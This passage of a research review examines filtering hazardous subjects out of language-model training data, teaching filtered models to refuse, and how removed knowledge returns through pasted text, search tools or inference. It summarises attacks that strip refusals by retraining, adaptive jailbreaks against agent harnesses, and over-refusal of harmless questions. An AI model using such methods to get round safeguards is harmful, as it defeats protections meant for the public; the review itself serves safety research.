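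A simpler method, which trains a model on general text only and then fine-tunes a small add-on for each subject, did nearly as well as GRAM when every text was correctly labelled. GRAM did better in two situations. Using several add-ons at once generally made each of them work worse, while GRAM's modules could be combined freely. And when half of the training text had no label, GRAM's average ratio on removed subjects was 0.60, against 0.85 for both filtering and the add-ons. Those two methods had to treat unlabelled text as harmless, so the core learned from it, whereas GRAM's modules seem to have absorbed much of it.

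As models grew from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, the gap between those with and without a subject widened for both filtering and GRAM. Roland and colleagues suggest that small models mostly learn general features of language, which they can learn from any text, while larger ones learn more subject-specific material. They did only one run at each of the two largest sizes. GRAM's score on the kept subject at 5 billion parameters was also suspiciously high, which they attribute to their training settings.

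All the main measurements are of text prediction, and nobody knows whether post-training would preserve the separation. The virology module also holds general virology learned from biomedical literature, so switching it off removes useful knowledge along with the dangerous knowledge, and no training method can separate the two where they are largely the same.

Before releasing the weights openly, the developer would have to delete the sensitive modules, since anyone who downloads a switched-off module can switch it on.

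### Training against the removed text

Filtering leaves a model ignorant of a subject but perfectly able to learn it. Glarou and Jaggi asked whether pretraining could also make the subject harder to learn. Their method, DETER, starts from the document filter that removes the most medical fifth of a corpus. It then uses the most medical of the removed documents, which make up 5% of the corpus, as examples of what not to predict. After every 50 ordinary training steps, the model takes one step in the opposite direction on this text:

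ordinary step: weights ← weights − η × (gradient of the loss on kept text)

suppression step: weights ← weights + c × η × (gradient of the loss on medical text)

Here η is the learning rate and c is the strength of suppression, set to 5 for most models and 3 for the largest. The second kind of step, known as gradient ascent, makes the medical text less likely. Applied to a finished model, it tends to badly damage general abilities. Glarou and Jaggi suggest that it does less harm during pretraining because the ordinary steps keep training the model to predict everything else. Gradient ascent also worked better than six more elaborate ways of suppressing the text.

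The table shows how many million tokens of medical papers each model then needed to catch up with an unfiltered one:

| Model size | Document filter | Document filter, then RMU | Token filter | DETER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 0.13 | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.39 |
| 224 million | 0.12 | 0.17 | 0.18 | 0.47 |
| 521 million | 0.12 | 0.16 | 0.18 | 1.58 |
| 1.03 billion | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.23 | 2.09 |

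At about 1 billion parameters, DETER needed more than 20 times as many tokens as filtering alone, and its advantage grew with every increase in model size. It had almost no effect on how well the model predicted general text. It affected performance on biology questions somewhat more than document filtering did, but less than token filtering did.

Two million tokens is only about 0.01% of what the model had trained on. The advantage also depends on the measure. When Glarou and Jaggi extended the attack to about 16 million tokens and scored the models on medical questions, DETER stayed ahead of document filtering, but by the end it was no better than token filtering.

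The advantage of token filtering over document filtering is also smaller in the table than in Rathi and Radford's results. Token filtering was about twice as hard to undo here, whereas their figures imply that it was nearly nine times as hard. The models in the table are smaller, and the two teams each trained their own classifiers, but neither difference clearly explains a gap that large.

Tests done before retraining can be misleading, as one failed variant of DETER shows. Training software keeps a running record of recent updates to smooth out the next one, and DETER keeps separate records for its ordinary and suppression steps. When the two kinds of step shared a record, the model seemed to know far less medicine at the end of pretraining, but nearly all of that difference disappeared within the first few steps of retraining. Sharing the record also did much more damage to the model's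 knowledge of biology.

DETER also depends more on the classifier's accuracy than filtering does. If the classifier ranks a harmless document among the most medical ones, DETER trains the model against it instead of just leaving it out. Glarou and Jaggi pretrained each model once, on a single subject, and haven't yet tried combining suppression with token filtering.

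## Can a model that lacks the knowledge still learn to refuse?

A developer who removes a subject from a model's training data will usually still want the model to refuse questions about it, because the model may otherwise invent an answer. Some researchers suspect that removal makes refusal harder to teach, because a model has to understand a harm before it can recognise a request for it.

A refusal can require anything from knowing a name to understanding the subject, and the experiments disagree partly because they test different points on that range. Suppose a magicians' guild tells a new stagehand never to discuss the Vanishing Lantern. He can turn away anyone who asks about it by name, even though he doesn't know how the trick works. But if someone asks how to make a lit lamp disappear in front of an audience, he may not notice that the question is about the same trick. And if the guild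 forbids him to discuss any trick that could hurt somebody, he needs to know a fair amount about tricks to follow the rule.

### Models that read less toxic text

Most of the evidence for the worry comes from research on toxic language, such as insults, threats and slurs. For *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023) trained 28 models of 1.5 billion parameters on different versions of two public corpora. In the toxicity experiments, they scored every document from 0 to 1 with Perspective, an automated tool trained on comments from online forums, and removed everything above a threshold. The strictest threshold cut one corpus to 61% of its original size. They then fine-tuned each model on labelled examples of offensive and harmless text and tested how well it could tell them apart.

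The most heavily filtered models produced the least toxic text but were the worst at identifying toxic text. A model trained with an inverse filter, which removed the *least* toxic documents, did best on every identification test. Every model had the same fine-tuning on labelled examples, so this evidently didn't make up for what the filtered models had missed in pretraining.

The loss was probably modest. In a related experiment, Longpre and colleagues removed whole sources of text from the second corpus. Removing its main collection of web pages, 27% of the data, lowered the average score on four toxicity identification tests from 88.6 to 86.9. Removing books, which made up only 7% of the data but contained a lot of toxic text, lowered it to 87.5. Removing computer code, 19% of the data, left it at 88.8, so training on less text doesn't by itself explain the drops. A drop of one or two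 points doesn't suggest that a model can't recognize toxic text, and classifying labelled examples is a different task from declining a request.

Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, asked whether toxic training text makes a model easier to correct afterwards. They began with a tiny artificial model that had to represent twelve patterns using only four dimensions of internal activity, so the patterns had to share space. They measured how far each pattern overlapped with the others:

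entanglement of pattern i = the largest value of |vᵢ · vⱼ| over every other pattern j

Here vᵢ is the direction, a vector of length 1, that the model uses to represent pattern i. A value of 1 means two patterns lie along the same line, and 0 means they are at right angles. Patterns that were rare in the training data were the most entangled, and adding more examples of them sharply reduced their entanglement. If toxicity works the same way, a model trained on little toxic text will represent toxicity along directions it also uses for unrelated ideas, and suppressing toxicity will damage those ideas too.

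To test this on language, the team trained models of about 1 billion parameters on 20 billion tokens of clean web text plus text from 4chan, an online forum known for abusive posts. The share of 4chan text ranged from 0% to 25%. Simple classifiers trained to detect toxic text from the models' internal activity did better on the 25% model than on the clean one, but only by about one percentage point on average.

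The gap grew much larger when the team tried to make the models less toxic. One method was steering, which shifts a model's internal activity away from the toxic direction as it writes. The table compares the clean model with the model trained on 10% 4chan text. Toxicity runs from 0 to 100, the loss is for ordinary web text, and lower is better for both.

| Treatment after pretraining | Clean: toxicity | Clean: loss | 10% 4chan: toxicity | 10% 4chan: loss |
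|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.40 | 2.60 | 49.50 | 2.62 |
| Prompt asking for respectful text | 32.12 | 2.62 | 29.07 | 2.62 |
| Weak steering | 36.30 | 2.63 | 16.25 | 2.65 |
| Strong steering | 19.82 | 2.88 | 2.63 | 3.23 |
| Fine-tuning on example conversations | 39.27 | 2.68 | 37.62 | 2.71 |
| Training on preferred and rejected answers | 38.86 | 2.71 | 27.45 | 2.73 |

The 4chan model started out more toxic than the clean model but ended up less toxic under every treatment. Strong steering reduced its toxicity the most but also damaged its general ability the most. With weak steering, the 4chan model was still less toxic and less damaged than the clean model with strong steering. Under steering, the benefit of 4chan text shrank when its share went above 10%. For ordinary fine-tuning on conversations, the treatment most like refusal training, the benefit was small at every share.

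The team also attacked the models with 200 harmful requests, using an automated search for wordings that would get an answer. Without steering, the attack succeeded 80% of the time on the clean model and 82% on the 4chan model. With strong steering, the rates fell to 46% and 38.5%. The gap between the two steered models is 15 requests out of 200, which could be chance, and the steered 4chan model was also more damaged. So the experiment gives good evidence that exposure to toxic text makes toxicity easier to suppress, but much weaker evidence that it helps a model withstand harmful requests.

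Maini and colleagues' work on SafeLM similarly found that training only on the safest pages made a model easier to prompt into harmful responses. In all three cases, however, the text that affected the results was offensive or unsuitable for a general audience. Longpre and colleagues also removed technical sources such as biomedical papers, but none of the three teams tested whether a model that lacked knowledge of a technical subject could still refuse questions about it.

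### Teaching filtered models to refuse medical questions

Rathi and Radford tested whether models that lacked medical knowledge could learn to refuse health questions. They took their 1.8-billion-parameter models, already trained to chat, and fine-tuned each one on common health questions paired with one-sentence refusals, and on ordinary requests from the Alpaca dataset, with medical requests removed, paired with normal answers. They then tried new questions of both kinds and had a Claude model judge which replies were refusals. They repeated the fine-tuning with three random seeds.

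The results depended on how the team had filtered the pretraining data:

- With token removal, which hides the medical words, the model refused health questions about twice as often as the unfiltered model. It refused ordinary requests no more often than the unfiltered model in any notable way.
- With loss masking, which leaves them readable, the model refused health questions slightly less often than the unfiltered model. It also answered ordinary requests normally.
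- With document filtering, the model refused ordinary requests almost as often as medical ones.

The filtered model refused twice as often as the unfiltered one, so the unfiltered model must have refused at most half of the new health questions. This refusal training was therefore fairly weak, and with more of it the unfiltered model might have caught up. The experiment is better evidence that a model without the knowledge can still learn to refuse than that lacking the knowledge reliably improves refusals.

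The poor result for document filtering also depended partly on the form of the refusal. When the team trained the models to refuse with a single special token instead of a sentence, the document-filtered model rarely refused ordinary requests and did only slightly worse than the unfiltered one. Token removal still did much better than the rest.

Before this refusal training, the filtered models did not tend to admit ignorance. When asked how to treat an arterial thrombus (a blood clot in an artery), the model trained with loss masking described it as an infection that mainly affects the heart. The chat training had taught the models to answer questions, and they answered these confidently and wrongly. A developer who wants a filtered model to say that it doesn't know will have to train it to do so.

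### Telling the familiar from the unfamiliar

Rathi and Radford propose that a model can learn to refuse questions about a removed subject because it only has to separate text that resembles its training data from text that doesn't. Toxic text is harder to separate this way because clean training data still contains nearly all the words in an insult, used in other settings, so the model has to work out what they mean together. Medical text is easier because token removal takes the medical words themselves out of the training data.

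Two of their findings fit this account. Simple classifiers trained on the filtered models' internal activity could tell medical tokens from other tokens almost as well as classifiers trained on the unfiltered model's activity, and the small gap closed as models grew. Loss masking also did not improve refusals. This would be expected if unfamiliarity is the cue for refusing, because a model trained with masking has still read the medical words as context.

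The behavior of the document-filtered model is harder to explain. It is still trained on medical passages scattered through ordinary pages, which would blur the difference between familiar and unfamiliar text. That might make it behave like the unfiltered model, but it doesn't explain why it refused so many ordinary requests.

Using unfamiliarity as a cue can make it harder to tell removed subjects apart. Rathi and Radford trained classifiers to distinguish neurology papers from infectious disease papers, two subjects within the removed domain. All the models were about equally good at telling either subject from non-medical text, but the token-filtered models were substantially worse than the unfiltered and document-filtered models at telling the two subjects from each other. Rathi and Radford conclude that filtering doesn't allow fine control over several removed subjects. They ran this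 test only on models of 61 million parameters, the smallest in the main series, so larger models may do better.

With weapons, the problem would arise where harmless and hazardous science are closely related. If a filter removes ordinary virology along with the dangerous parts, a student's question about a vaccine and a dangerous request may look equally unfamiliar to the model. It could learn to refuse both, but it would struggle to learn to refuse only the dangerous one. A narrower filter avoids some of this, because the model keeps enough ordinary virology to recognise the student's question.

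If a model learned to decline whatever it hadn't read about, it might also refuse harmless questions about subjects its training corpus covers thinly, such as a minor dialect or an obscure board game. The Alpaca requests don't test this because they are mostly about everyday matters. A better test of over-refusal would include harmless questions about subjects the model had barely seen.

The models were still exposed to some medicine. The team kept text on public health, psychiatry and healthcare policy, and their classifier missed some medical tokens, so the models were probably trained on plenty of text about illness in general terms. That resembles the stagehand who has heard of the Vanishing Lantern without knowing how it works. Developers should probably aim for the same with weapons, keeping the history and policy debates in the training data while removing the technical detail. No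 experiment here compares that approach with removing every mention.

### Does filtering work only for facts?

O'Brien and colleagues generalize their guess about why filtering worked for biology but not for toxic text. They hypothesize that filtering builds durable safeguards against precise knowledge but not against propensities, such as toxicity, attempting to comply with harmful requests, and acting on a particular set of principles. A model can do any of these without precise facts, so removing documents doesn't take away anything it needs.

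This claim is narrower than that of Maini and colleagues and of Li, Chen and colleagues, who argue that models sometimes have to understand harmful behaviour to resist it. O'Brien and colleagues accept that this may be true of propensities but deny that it is true of facts.

To test the part about propensities, the researchers took two 1.7-billion-parameter chat models released by Maini and colleagues, one trained on unfiltered data and the other on data filtered for toxic and harmful text. They attacked both models in several ways, then measured how often each complied with 250 new harmful requests. One attack retrained the models for 1,218 steps on 3,900 examples of harmful answers. Another, few-shot prompting, put example exchanges in the prompt before the request.

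The filtered models were only slightly more resistant to retraining and substantially more vulnerable to few-shot prompts. Their general ability was about the same. Circuit breaking worked on these models, although retraining had quickly undone it in the biology experiments. The results appear only in a chart, without exact figures in the text. O'Brien and colleagues warn that models this small may not represent large ones.

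The results fit the hypothesis, but other explanations fit them too. SafeLM's filter judged pages largely by tone, so it may have failed because it targeted the wrong text. The two sets of experiments also differed in model size, filter breadth and measure of success. In the biology experiments, O'Brien and colleagues counted correct exam answers. Here, a grader scored both whether a model tried to comply and whether it succeeded, so a model that agreed eagerly but gave useless instructions would still earn some credit. That is a sensible measure of willingness, but it can hide a loss of useful knowledge.

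Rathi and Radford's refusal experiment doesn't contradict the hypothesis, which concerns what filtering can achieve without refusal demonstrations. Refusing is a propensity, and the model trained with token removal learned it well, but it did so from demonstrations given after pretraining. The experiment does count against the broader worry that a model must know a subject in detail before it can decline to discuss it.

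A fair test would vary only the kind of content removed. Researchers would filter one copy of a corpus for a technical subject and another for a behaviour such as insulting people, using equally accurate classifiers and removing about as much text each time. They would then retrain both models for the same number of steps on equally good data. It would be strong evidence against the hypothesis if the behaviour took as long to return as the technical subject, or if technical knowledge came back as easily as toxicity does. The medical and protein experiments by Glarou and Jaggi and by Maiwald and colleagues, in which filtered models recovered easily, already provide some evidence against it. But they measured how well models predict text or the effects of mutations, while O'Brien and colleagues' claim is about facts a model can give a user.

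Someone running the test would have to decide beforehand which behaviours count as knowledge. Otherwise they could easily call a behaviour a propensity whenever filtering fails to stop it. Many harmful requests involve both. Helping with a request for working malware, for instance, takes technical facts as well as willingness. One could instead estimate how many documents in a corpus contain what a behaviour requires, and predict that the effect of filtering will last longest when that number is small.

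Rathi and Radford suggest that developers could also filter training data to shape a model's character, or cut back on stories about misbehaving AI to make the model less likely to misbehave. They think their results will probably extend to these uses. If O'Brien and colleagues' hypothesis is right, such gains would not last under retraining. Testing this disagreement would be more informative than showing again that filtering a technical subject lowers an exam score.

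### "I don't know" and "I won't"

Refusals that look alike can have different causes, because a model may decline when it can't answer or when it could answer but shouldn't. In *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*, Son, Kim and colleagues (2026) call the first a knowledge-based refusal and the second a safety-based refusal. They looked inside models to see whether the two share a mechanism.

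They wrote 213 sets of four closely matched questions. One question might ask how to find the phone number of somebody who doesn't exist, which calls for "I don't know". A second might ask the same about a real private person, which calls for "I won't". The other two change as little as possible but have proper answers. The team ran the questions on three chat models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, and on versions of those models that they had trained further on both kinds of refusal. They kept a set only if all six models refused the first two questions and answered the others.

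For each kind of refusal, they calculated a direction in the model's internal activity at every layer:

refusal direction = average of (activity on the refused question − activity on its matched answerable question)

The two directions were similar, with a cosine similarity of 0.70 to 0.79 at the layer where they agreed most, between a quarter and halfway through the network. They differed clearly only in the last layers, where knowledge-based refusals moved towards words such as "presently" and safety-based ones towards "illegal" and "privacy". Son and colleagues conclude that the refusal is determined in earlier layers than the reason for it.

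A classifier trained to spot safety-based refusals could also identify knowledge-based ones with 80% to 86% accuracy, but one trained on knowledge-based refusals identified safety-based ones with only 58% to 63% accuracy. Guessing would score 50%. The team also added each direction to the models' activity while the models answered harmless questions. This generally made them refuse more, strongly in Meta's model and weakly in Google's. Adding the part of a direction specific to one kind of refusal could change the reason the model gave.

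Son and colleagues didn't test any models trained on filtered data, so we can only infer what kind of refusal such a model gives. The wording won't show this, because a model copies the wording of its refusal demonstrations whether or not it has any knowledge of the subject. But if Rathi and Radford are right that unfamiliarity triggers the refusal, then the refusal is closer to "I don't know", even when it is worded as "I can't help with that subject". The guild's developer could teach a model trained without the handbooks to reply that it has promised to keep the Vanishing Lantern secret, but the model would then still be refusing mainly because the Lantern is unfamiliar to it.

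The distinction would affect whether the refusals last after the model learns more. A filtered model that refuses because a subject is unfamiliar may lose that cue if someone retrains it on the missing texts. Learning more facts should not have this effect on a model that refuses because it recognises a harmful purpose, although retraining can remove its refusals in other ways.

The lopsided overlap also suggests that a developer shouldn't count on one kind of refusal training to provide the other. A model that has learned to decline unfamiliar questions may not have learned to decline a harmful request that it can answer, such as one that draws on ordinary chemistry the filter left in. The classifiers' poor transfer doesn't prove that training transfers poorly, and Son and colleagues didn't test whether it does. They did find that models kept their general ability when taught knowledge-based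 refusals first and safety-based refusals second. The reverse order produced high rates of safety refusals but made the models much less able and less accurate on factual questions.

To check what kind of refusal a filtered model gives, researchers could train one with token removal, teach it to refuse the missing subject, and compare its activity in the last layers with the two directions. They could then retrain the model on the subject in small steps and see whether it refuses less often as its answers improve.

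## Can a model without the knowledge still give dangerous help?

Knowledge that a developer keeps out of training can still reach a model's answers in three ways. A user can paste it into the prompt, for example a page from one of the Vanishing Lantern handbooks. A model with a search tool can find the page on the web. Or the model can work out the trick from other things it read in training, such as a supplier's catalogue of stage mirrors and a critic's account of what the audience saw. Filtering the training data can't stop a model from using pasted text or search results, and it prevents inference only if it also removes the clues.

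### Text supplied by the user

To measure how much supplied text helps, O'Brien and colleagues had Claude 3.7 Sonnet turn 1,000 abstracts from the papers in WMDP's biology forget set into 1,000 multiple-choice questions. They asked for questions that an expert could answer from memory and a non-expert would find hard without the abstract but trivial with it. They tested each model closed-book, with only the question, and open-book, with the abstract in the prompt.

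The filtered models did little better than guessing on closed-book questions but came close to the unfiltered model on open-book ones. O'Brien and colleagues think the small remaining gap may arise because a model does best when it can combine what it remembers with what it is reading.

The test was easy for the models because each question's answer was in a single paragraph that was always included in the prompt. Someone working on a real project would have to combine many documents, notice where they disagree and fill in steps the documents leave out. A filtered model might do much worse at this because it lacks the background. But the tested models were fairly weak and had no chat training, and a stronger model would probably get more out of the same text.

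Circuit breaking closed the gap that filtering left. It disrupts a model's internal activity on hazardous text, whether that text comes from training or from the prompt. Filtered models with circuit breaking resisted answering correctly even when the abstract contained the answer. Adding latent adversarial training, which disturbs a model's internal activity to bring out unwanted behaviour and trains the model against it, gave the same result. Circuit breaking added little, if anything, to the filtered models' resistance to retraining.

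No combination of defences withstood an attack that both retrained the model and gave it an abstract to read. This is likely because retraining undoes circuit breaking and the abstract supplies the information that the filter removed.

The open-book result also has an advantage for a company that serves its model through an interface. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that such a company could filter its model and connect it to a database of dual-use knowledge only for trusted users. Circuit breaking would interfere with this, since a model that can't process hazardous text can't read it for a trusted virologist either.

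### Search tools and the person who could search alone

Unlearned models can also get facts back by searching. *Forgotten in Weights, Recovered by Tools* (2026) describes a model that was asked which collection of novellas marked Stephen King's major departure from horror. It named the wrong books from memory but correctly answered *Different Seasons* when it could search the web. In the paper's examples, after a second stage of training, the model either didn't search or searched and then asked for clarification instead of answering. These examples don't show how often the training works.

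O'Brien and colleagues respond to the worry about search in a footnote, arguing that if a model can find harmful information with a search tool, a person could use the same tool, so the model probably adds little. This is convincing if the hard part is finding the information. But if the hard part is understanding it, choosing between sources and turning them into a plan, then an agent (a model that uses tools to carry out a task over many steps) adds a lot by doing this for the user. Anthropic has also argued that tool use weakens filtering.

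The best evidence on a large filtered model comes from gpt-oss, OpenAI's open-weight model. OpenAI used the CBRN filters from an earlier model to remove hazardous biology from the pretraining data, and roughly halved several other biology datasets. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) then simulated a skilled attacker with a computing budget in the millions of dollars. They retrained the model to stop refusing and to get better at biology tasks, with a web browser available. Most of the improvement came from removing refusals and from browsing.

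The retrained model performed about as well as OpenAI's o3 on a set of external biology tests. OpenAI had judged o3 to be below the level at which a model gives novices meaningful help in creating a known biological threat. The retrained model was still worse than human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory protocols. So search made a filtered model more useful, but not more capable than the better models of the time.

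Wallace and colleagues also compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a model of similar general ability whose developers had not halved the biology data. With refusals removed from both, they did about equally well on biology. Halving some datasets apparently made little difference, as one would expect if the remaining half covers much the same facts. The comparison doesn't measure the effect of the hazard filter, because the team did not train a version of gpt-oss without it. They acknowledge that putting the filtered documents back might have improved the model further.

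Two studies of human novices bear on the footnote more directly, and their results differ. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 people difficult biology problems to solve on a computer, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Some could use several leading models of 2025, and the others had only the internet. Those with models were 4.16 times as accurate (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). Models working alone often did better than the people using them. The internet-only group could search freely, so search alone was a poor substitute for a model.

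For one virology task, Zhang and colleagues gave participants the published paper it was based on, and they think this probably shrank the models' advantage. If so, the models helped novices partly by finding the right source, which the footnote assumes people can do for themselves.

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues ran a randomised trial in a physical laboratory (*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, 2026). In it, 153 novices worked without guidance for eight weeks on tasks that model part of a virology workflow. Everyone could search the web, and about half could also use leading models with their safety classifiers switched off. Four of the 77 people with models completed the core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without. Pooling all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible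 range from 0.74 to 2.62. People with models tended to get further through the steps, but both groups rated YouTube as the most helpful resource.

The footnote therefore holds up fairly well for laboratory work with the models of mid-2025, where hands-on skill was the main obstacle, but badly for analysis and planning on a computer. Later models are also much better at carrying out long tasks. But both studies used ordinary commercial models, and neither separated what the models had learned in training from what they looked up. A trial could do so by giving novices either a search engine, a filtered model that can search, or an unfiltered model that can search, and comparing how well each group did. If the two groups with models did equally well, filtering would add little protection when a model can search.

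### Refusals inside agents

Filtering doesn't stop a model from using search results, so a developer has to rely on the model to refuse or on a check outside it. Refusals seem to weaken when a model can search. *Safety Degradation in AI Agents* (2025) tested five language models on two sets of biased requests and two sets of harmful ones, and refusal rates fell on all four sets once the models could retrieve outside information. Adding safety instructions to the prompt only partly restored them. A likely cause is that instructions such as "search the web" lead the model to focus on completing a task rather than judging it. The named models were small, with 3 to 7 billion parameters.

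The effect also appears in recent commercial models, though unevenly. Lee, Sriram and Erichson (2026), in *Do AI-for-Science Agents Preserve Model Safety?*, tested four OpenAI models in five research agents built for chemistry and biology. An agent's software, or harness, gives the model instructions and tools and may call it many times for one request. The team sent each model 50 harmful chemistry requests, with and without a harness. They tried each request three times and counted the request as a success if any attempt produced a harmful answer.

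| Model | Plain requests, no harness | Plain requests, five harnesses | Adaptive attack, no harness | Adaptive attack, five harnesses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 2% | 2% to 72% | 56% | 36% to 76% |
| GPT-5.5 | | 0 to 46 points higher | 2% | 38% to 60% |
| GPT-5.6-Luna | | 2 points lower to 18 points higher | 10% | 28% to 66% |
| GPT-6-Luna | | 0 to 2 points lower | 2% | 8% to 30% |

The adaptive attack automatically rewords a request in response to the model's replies, and the team ran it once per request. With plain requests, the newest model, GPT-6-Luna, kept its refusals in all five harnesses. Under the adaptive attack, even GPT-6-Luna complied more often in every harness.

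Each of the 50 requests counts for 2%, so the small differences mean little, but the large ones are unlikely to be due to chance. GPT-5.5, one of the four models tested, graded all the answers, and no chemist checked whether they were correct, so the figures measure willingness to help better than they measure real danger. Lee, Sriram and Erichson didn't isolate the cause, which could be the instructions, the extra context, the tools or the repeated calls. They recommend retesting the whole agent whenever any of these changes. A developer who measures refusals only in a chat window may overestimate how often the model refuses when it runs as an agent.

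### Working out the missing facts

A model might also infer a removed fact from evidence spread across many harmless documents. Treutlein, Choi and colleagues (2024) tested a simple version of this in *Connecting the Dots*. They fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on about 25,000 statements, each giving the distance or direction between a known city and one of five cities identified only by a code, such as "City 50337". The known city was always at least 2,000 kilometres from the coded one, so no single statement revealed the answer. When asked which city a code stood for, the model was right 56% of the time. It could also answer questions that depended on the city, such as what people commonly eat there.

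The model seems to have worked out the cities during training. When the team instead put up to 200 of the statements in the prompt and asked the same questions, without letting the model reason step by step, it essentially failed. GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on all four tasks where the team compared them.

Treutlein and colleagues thought it unlikely that the models of 2024 could infer hidden facts from scattered clues in situations that mattered for safety. Their models had thousands of clean clues about each hidden fact, all linked by a code name, while a web corpus might contain a handful of clues among billions of unrelated sentences. That judgement is now two years old, and the improvement from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 suggests that more capable models are better at this.

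Later research has extended the finding. *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) reports that models can use facts from earlier training to make inferences about data they train on afterwards. *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences* (2026) summarises experiments on behaviour, including one in which a model fine-tuned to give nineteenth-century bird names began to act as if it were living in that century. These results don't show that a large model can reconstruct a technical fact filtered out of its pretraining data, and there seems to be no public test of that at the scale of current commercial models.

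Li, Tang and colleagues found that tiny models inferred forbidden answers about an invented world of drugs from the statements that were left. But the filtered 6.9-billion-parameter models in *Deep Ignorance* did about as badly as guessing when each answer option was scored separately, so they can't have reconstructed much biology. Wallace and colleagues suspect that many harmful abilities depend more on combining knowledge of the world than on reasoning. If they are right, a model without the knowledge can't easily make up for it by reasoning.

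A filtered model that seems to have inferred a fact may have learned it from text the filter missed. Rathi and Radford note in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* that early language models sometimes seemed to know things that were absent from their training data. GPT-2, for instance, learned its French from quotations scattered through that data. Before concluding that a filtered model inferred a fact, a researcher would have to check that no document in its training data states it.

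Even a perfect filter wouldn't rule inference out. *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (2026) treats training as a channel that carries information from documents to parameters. If the filter removes every harmful document, and the remaining text is independent of those documents, then

mutual information between the removed documents and the parameters = 0

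Deeb and Roger's definition of removal is stricter, because it requires the parameters to carry no information about the *answer*. A developer can satisfy the equation and still fail their test if text the model did read implies the answer. The paper also shows that a quick adjustment to a model's weights can reverse which of two *Deep Ignorance* models relearns faster, without removing any more data or changing how the released model behaves. Slow relearning alone therefore doesn't prove that information is missing.

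### What to pair with what

Refusals depend on the request, so in principle they work wherever the knowledge comes from, while filtering the training data helps only if the model would have got the knowledge from that data.

| How the knowledge returns | Refusals | Filtering | Circuit breaking |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user supplies it | Can work if the request is recognisably harmful | Almost no protection | Works until someone retrains the model |
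| The model searches for it | Can work, but weaker in many agents | Almost no protection if the page is online | Probably the same as for supplied text |
| The model infers it | Can work if the question is recognisably harmful | Works if the filter also removes the clues | Untested |

A developer that serves its model through an interface has good reason to combine filtering with refusals and classifiers. Filtering limits what a jailbreak can extract from the model's memory, while refusals and classifiers deal with text that the user or a search tool supplies. The developer also runs the search tool and can block it from fetching certain pages. Wallace and colleagues did this during testing to keep models from looking up the answers, but a complete list of dangerous pages would be much harder to maintain than a list of pages with exam answers.

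With an open-weight model, a user can retrain away the refusals and circuit breaking, connect any search tool, and paste in any document. Filtering still makes the model worse at recalling the subject, but it doesn't stop the model from reading about it. O'Brien and colleagues call for new post-training methods that survive retraining and prevent a model from recalling dangerous knowledge or reasoning about it. Until such a method exists, the developer of an open-weight model has to assume that the model will be able to use any relevant document its users can find.

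## What does removal cost, and what have developers chosen?

Doctors, students and vaccine researchers ask about much of the same science as someone who wants to build a weapon, so a model that can't help the attacker will also help legitimate users less. Developers have to decide whether the protection is worth that loss. Several of them rely mainly on refusals and on classifiers that screen conversations, and they publish little about what they leave out of their training data.

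### What a filter takes with it

Any unintended loss is mostly in related sciences. When Chen and colleagues filtered too aggressively, they mainly damaged the model's knowledge of ordinary chemistry and biology, but they detected no loss at the threshold they recommend. Rathi and Radford deliberately removed medicine, and the resulting model treated a cold as a lack of heat. A weapons filter would remove far less, but nobody has published a measurement of the loss in the closest subjects, such as virology.

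Kyle O'Brien, who led the *Deep Ignorance* study with Stephen Casper, says developers can avoid some of the damage. His team replaced the documents it had flagged with extra text on general biology, which prevented most of the loss of harmless knowledge. This probably works well for textbook biology, which thousands of documents repeat, but it can't bring back a fact that appeared only in the removed documents.

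The same goes for harmless documents that a filter removes by mistake. The *Deep Ignorance* filter removed an article about a cancelled basketball tournament, but that loss does no harm because the web has many other articles about basketball. But if it removes one of the few papers on a rare infection, the model may never learn about that infection. In the Lantern example, the filter flagged an architect's survey of an old theatre, and that survey may be the only description of the building.

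Changing the filtering policy later also takes a lot of compute, because a developer that wants to filter out one more subject has to repeat the whole pretraining run. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives unusually full figures for the company's first open-weight model. Reflection AI pretrained Beam, which has 501 billion parameters, on 6,144 GPUs for about 20 days, not counting time when it used the machines for other work. That is roughly 3 million GPU-hours, about 200 times what each model in *Deep Ignorance* took.

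It would also have to repeat the later stages. Reflection AI used about 10,500 GPUs for four weeks of reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and learns from its scores. If all of them ran throughout, that stage took about 7 million GPU-hours, more than twice as many as pretraining.

Refusal training also makes a model less helpful, but a developer can adjust the balance in weeks and keep the same pretrained model. On Reflection AI's own safety tests, its model Beam turns away or redirects 88.9% of harmful requests and answers 81.5% of harmless ones. During reinforcement learning, the safety-trained version of Beam became 8.3% better at refusing harmful requests and 10.5% worse at answering harmless ones, both in relative terms. Merging that version with a more capable one then recovered most of the lost helpfulness but gave up about half of the gain in refusals.

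### Why Anthropic didn't rely on filtering

In 2026 Jerry Wei, who works on safeguards against misuse at Anthropic, explained on X why the company had looked into filtering information about chemical and biological weapons out of training data and decided that it wasn't the right fit. He said the main advantage of filtering is that it still protects when someone jailbreaks the model or steals its parameters.

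Anthropic found, however, that removing only text directly about chemical and biological weapons had a fairly small effect on what its models could do in those subjects. Broader filtering gave mixed results. Wei thought that more research could have improved them, but probably only by removing so much biology and chemistry that the models would become much less useful to scientists. He wasn't sure the reduction in risk would justify that loss.

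He also expected filtering to matter less as models use tools to do their own research. He wrote that Anthropic had tried filtering "this kind of data" too, but that the filtering had not given enough assurance against misuse. He didn't say exactly which data he meant.

Anthropic relies instead on Constitutional Classifiers, which screen conversations for dangerous content. Wei argued that the company can update them quickly against a new jailbreak and adapt them to a different threat. He limited his conclusion to chemical and biological weapons and said that filtering might still make sense for material with few harmless uses.

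Wei gave no figures, so his claims are hard to check. They may still be consistent with the more optimistic post by Chen and colleagues, because someone concerned with practical help with a weapon could reasonably call a drop of 2.9 points on a multiple-choice test small.

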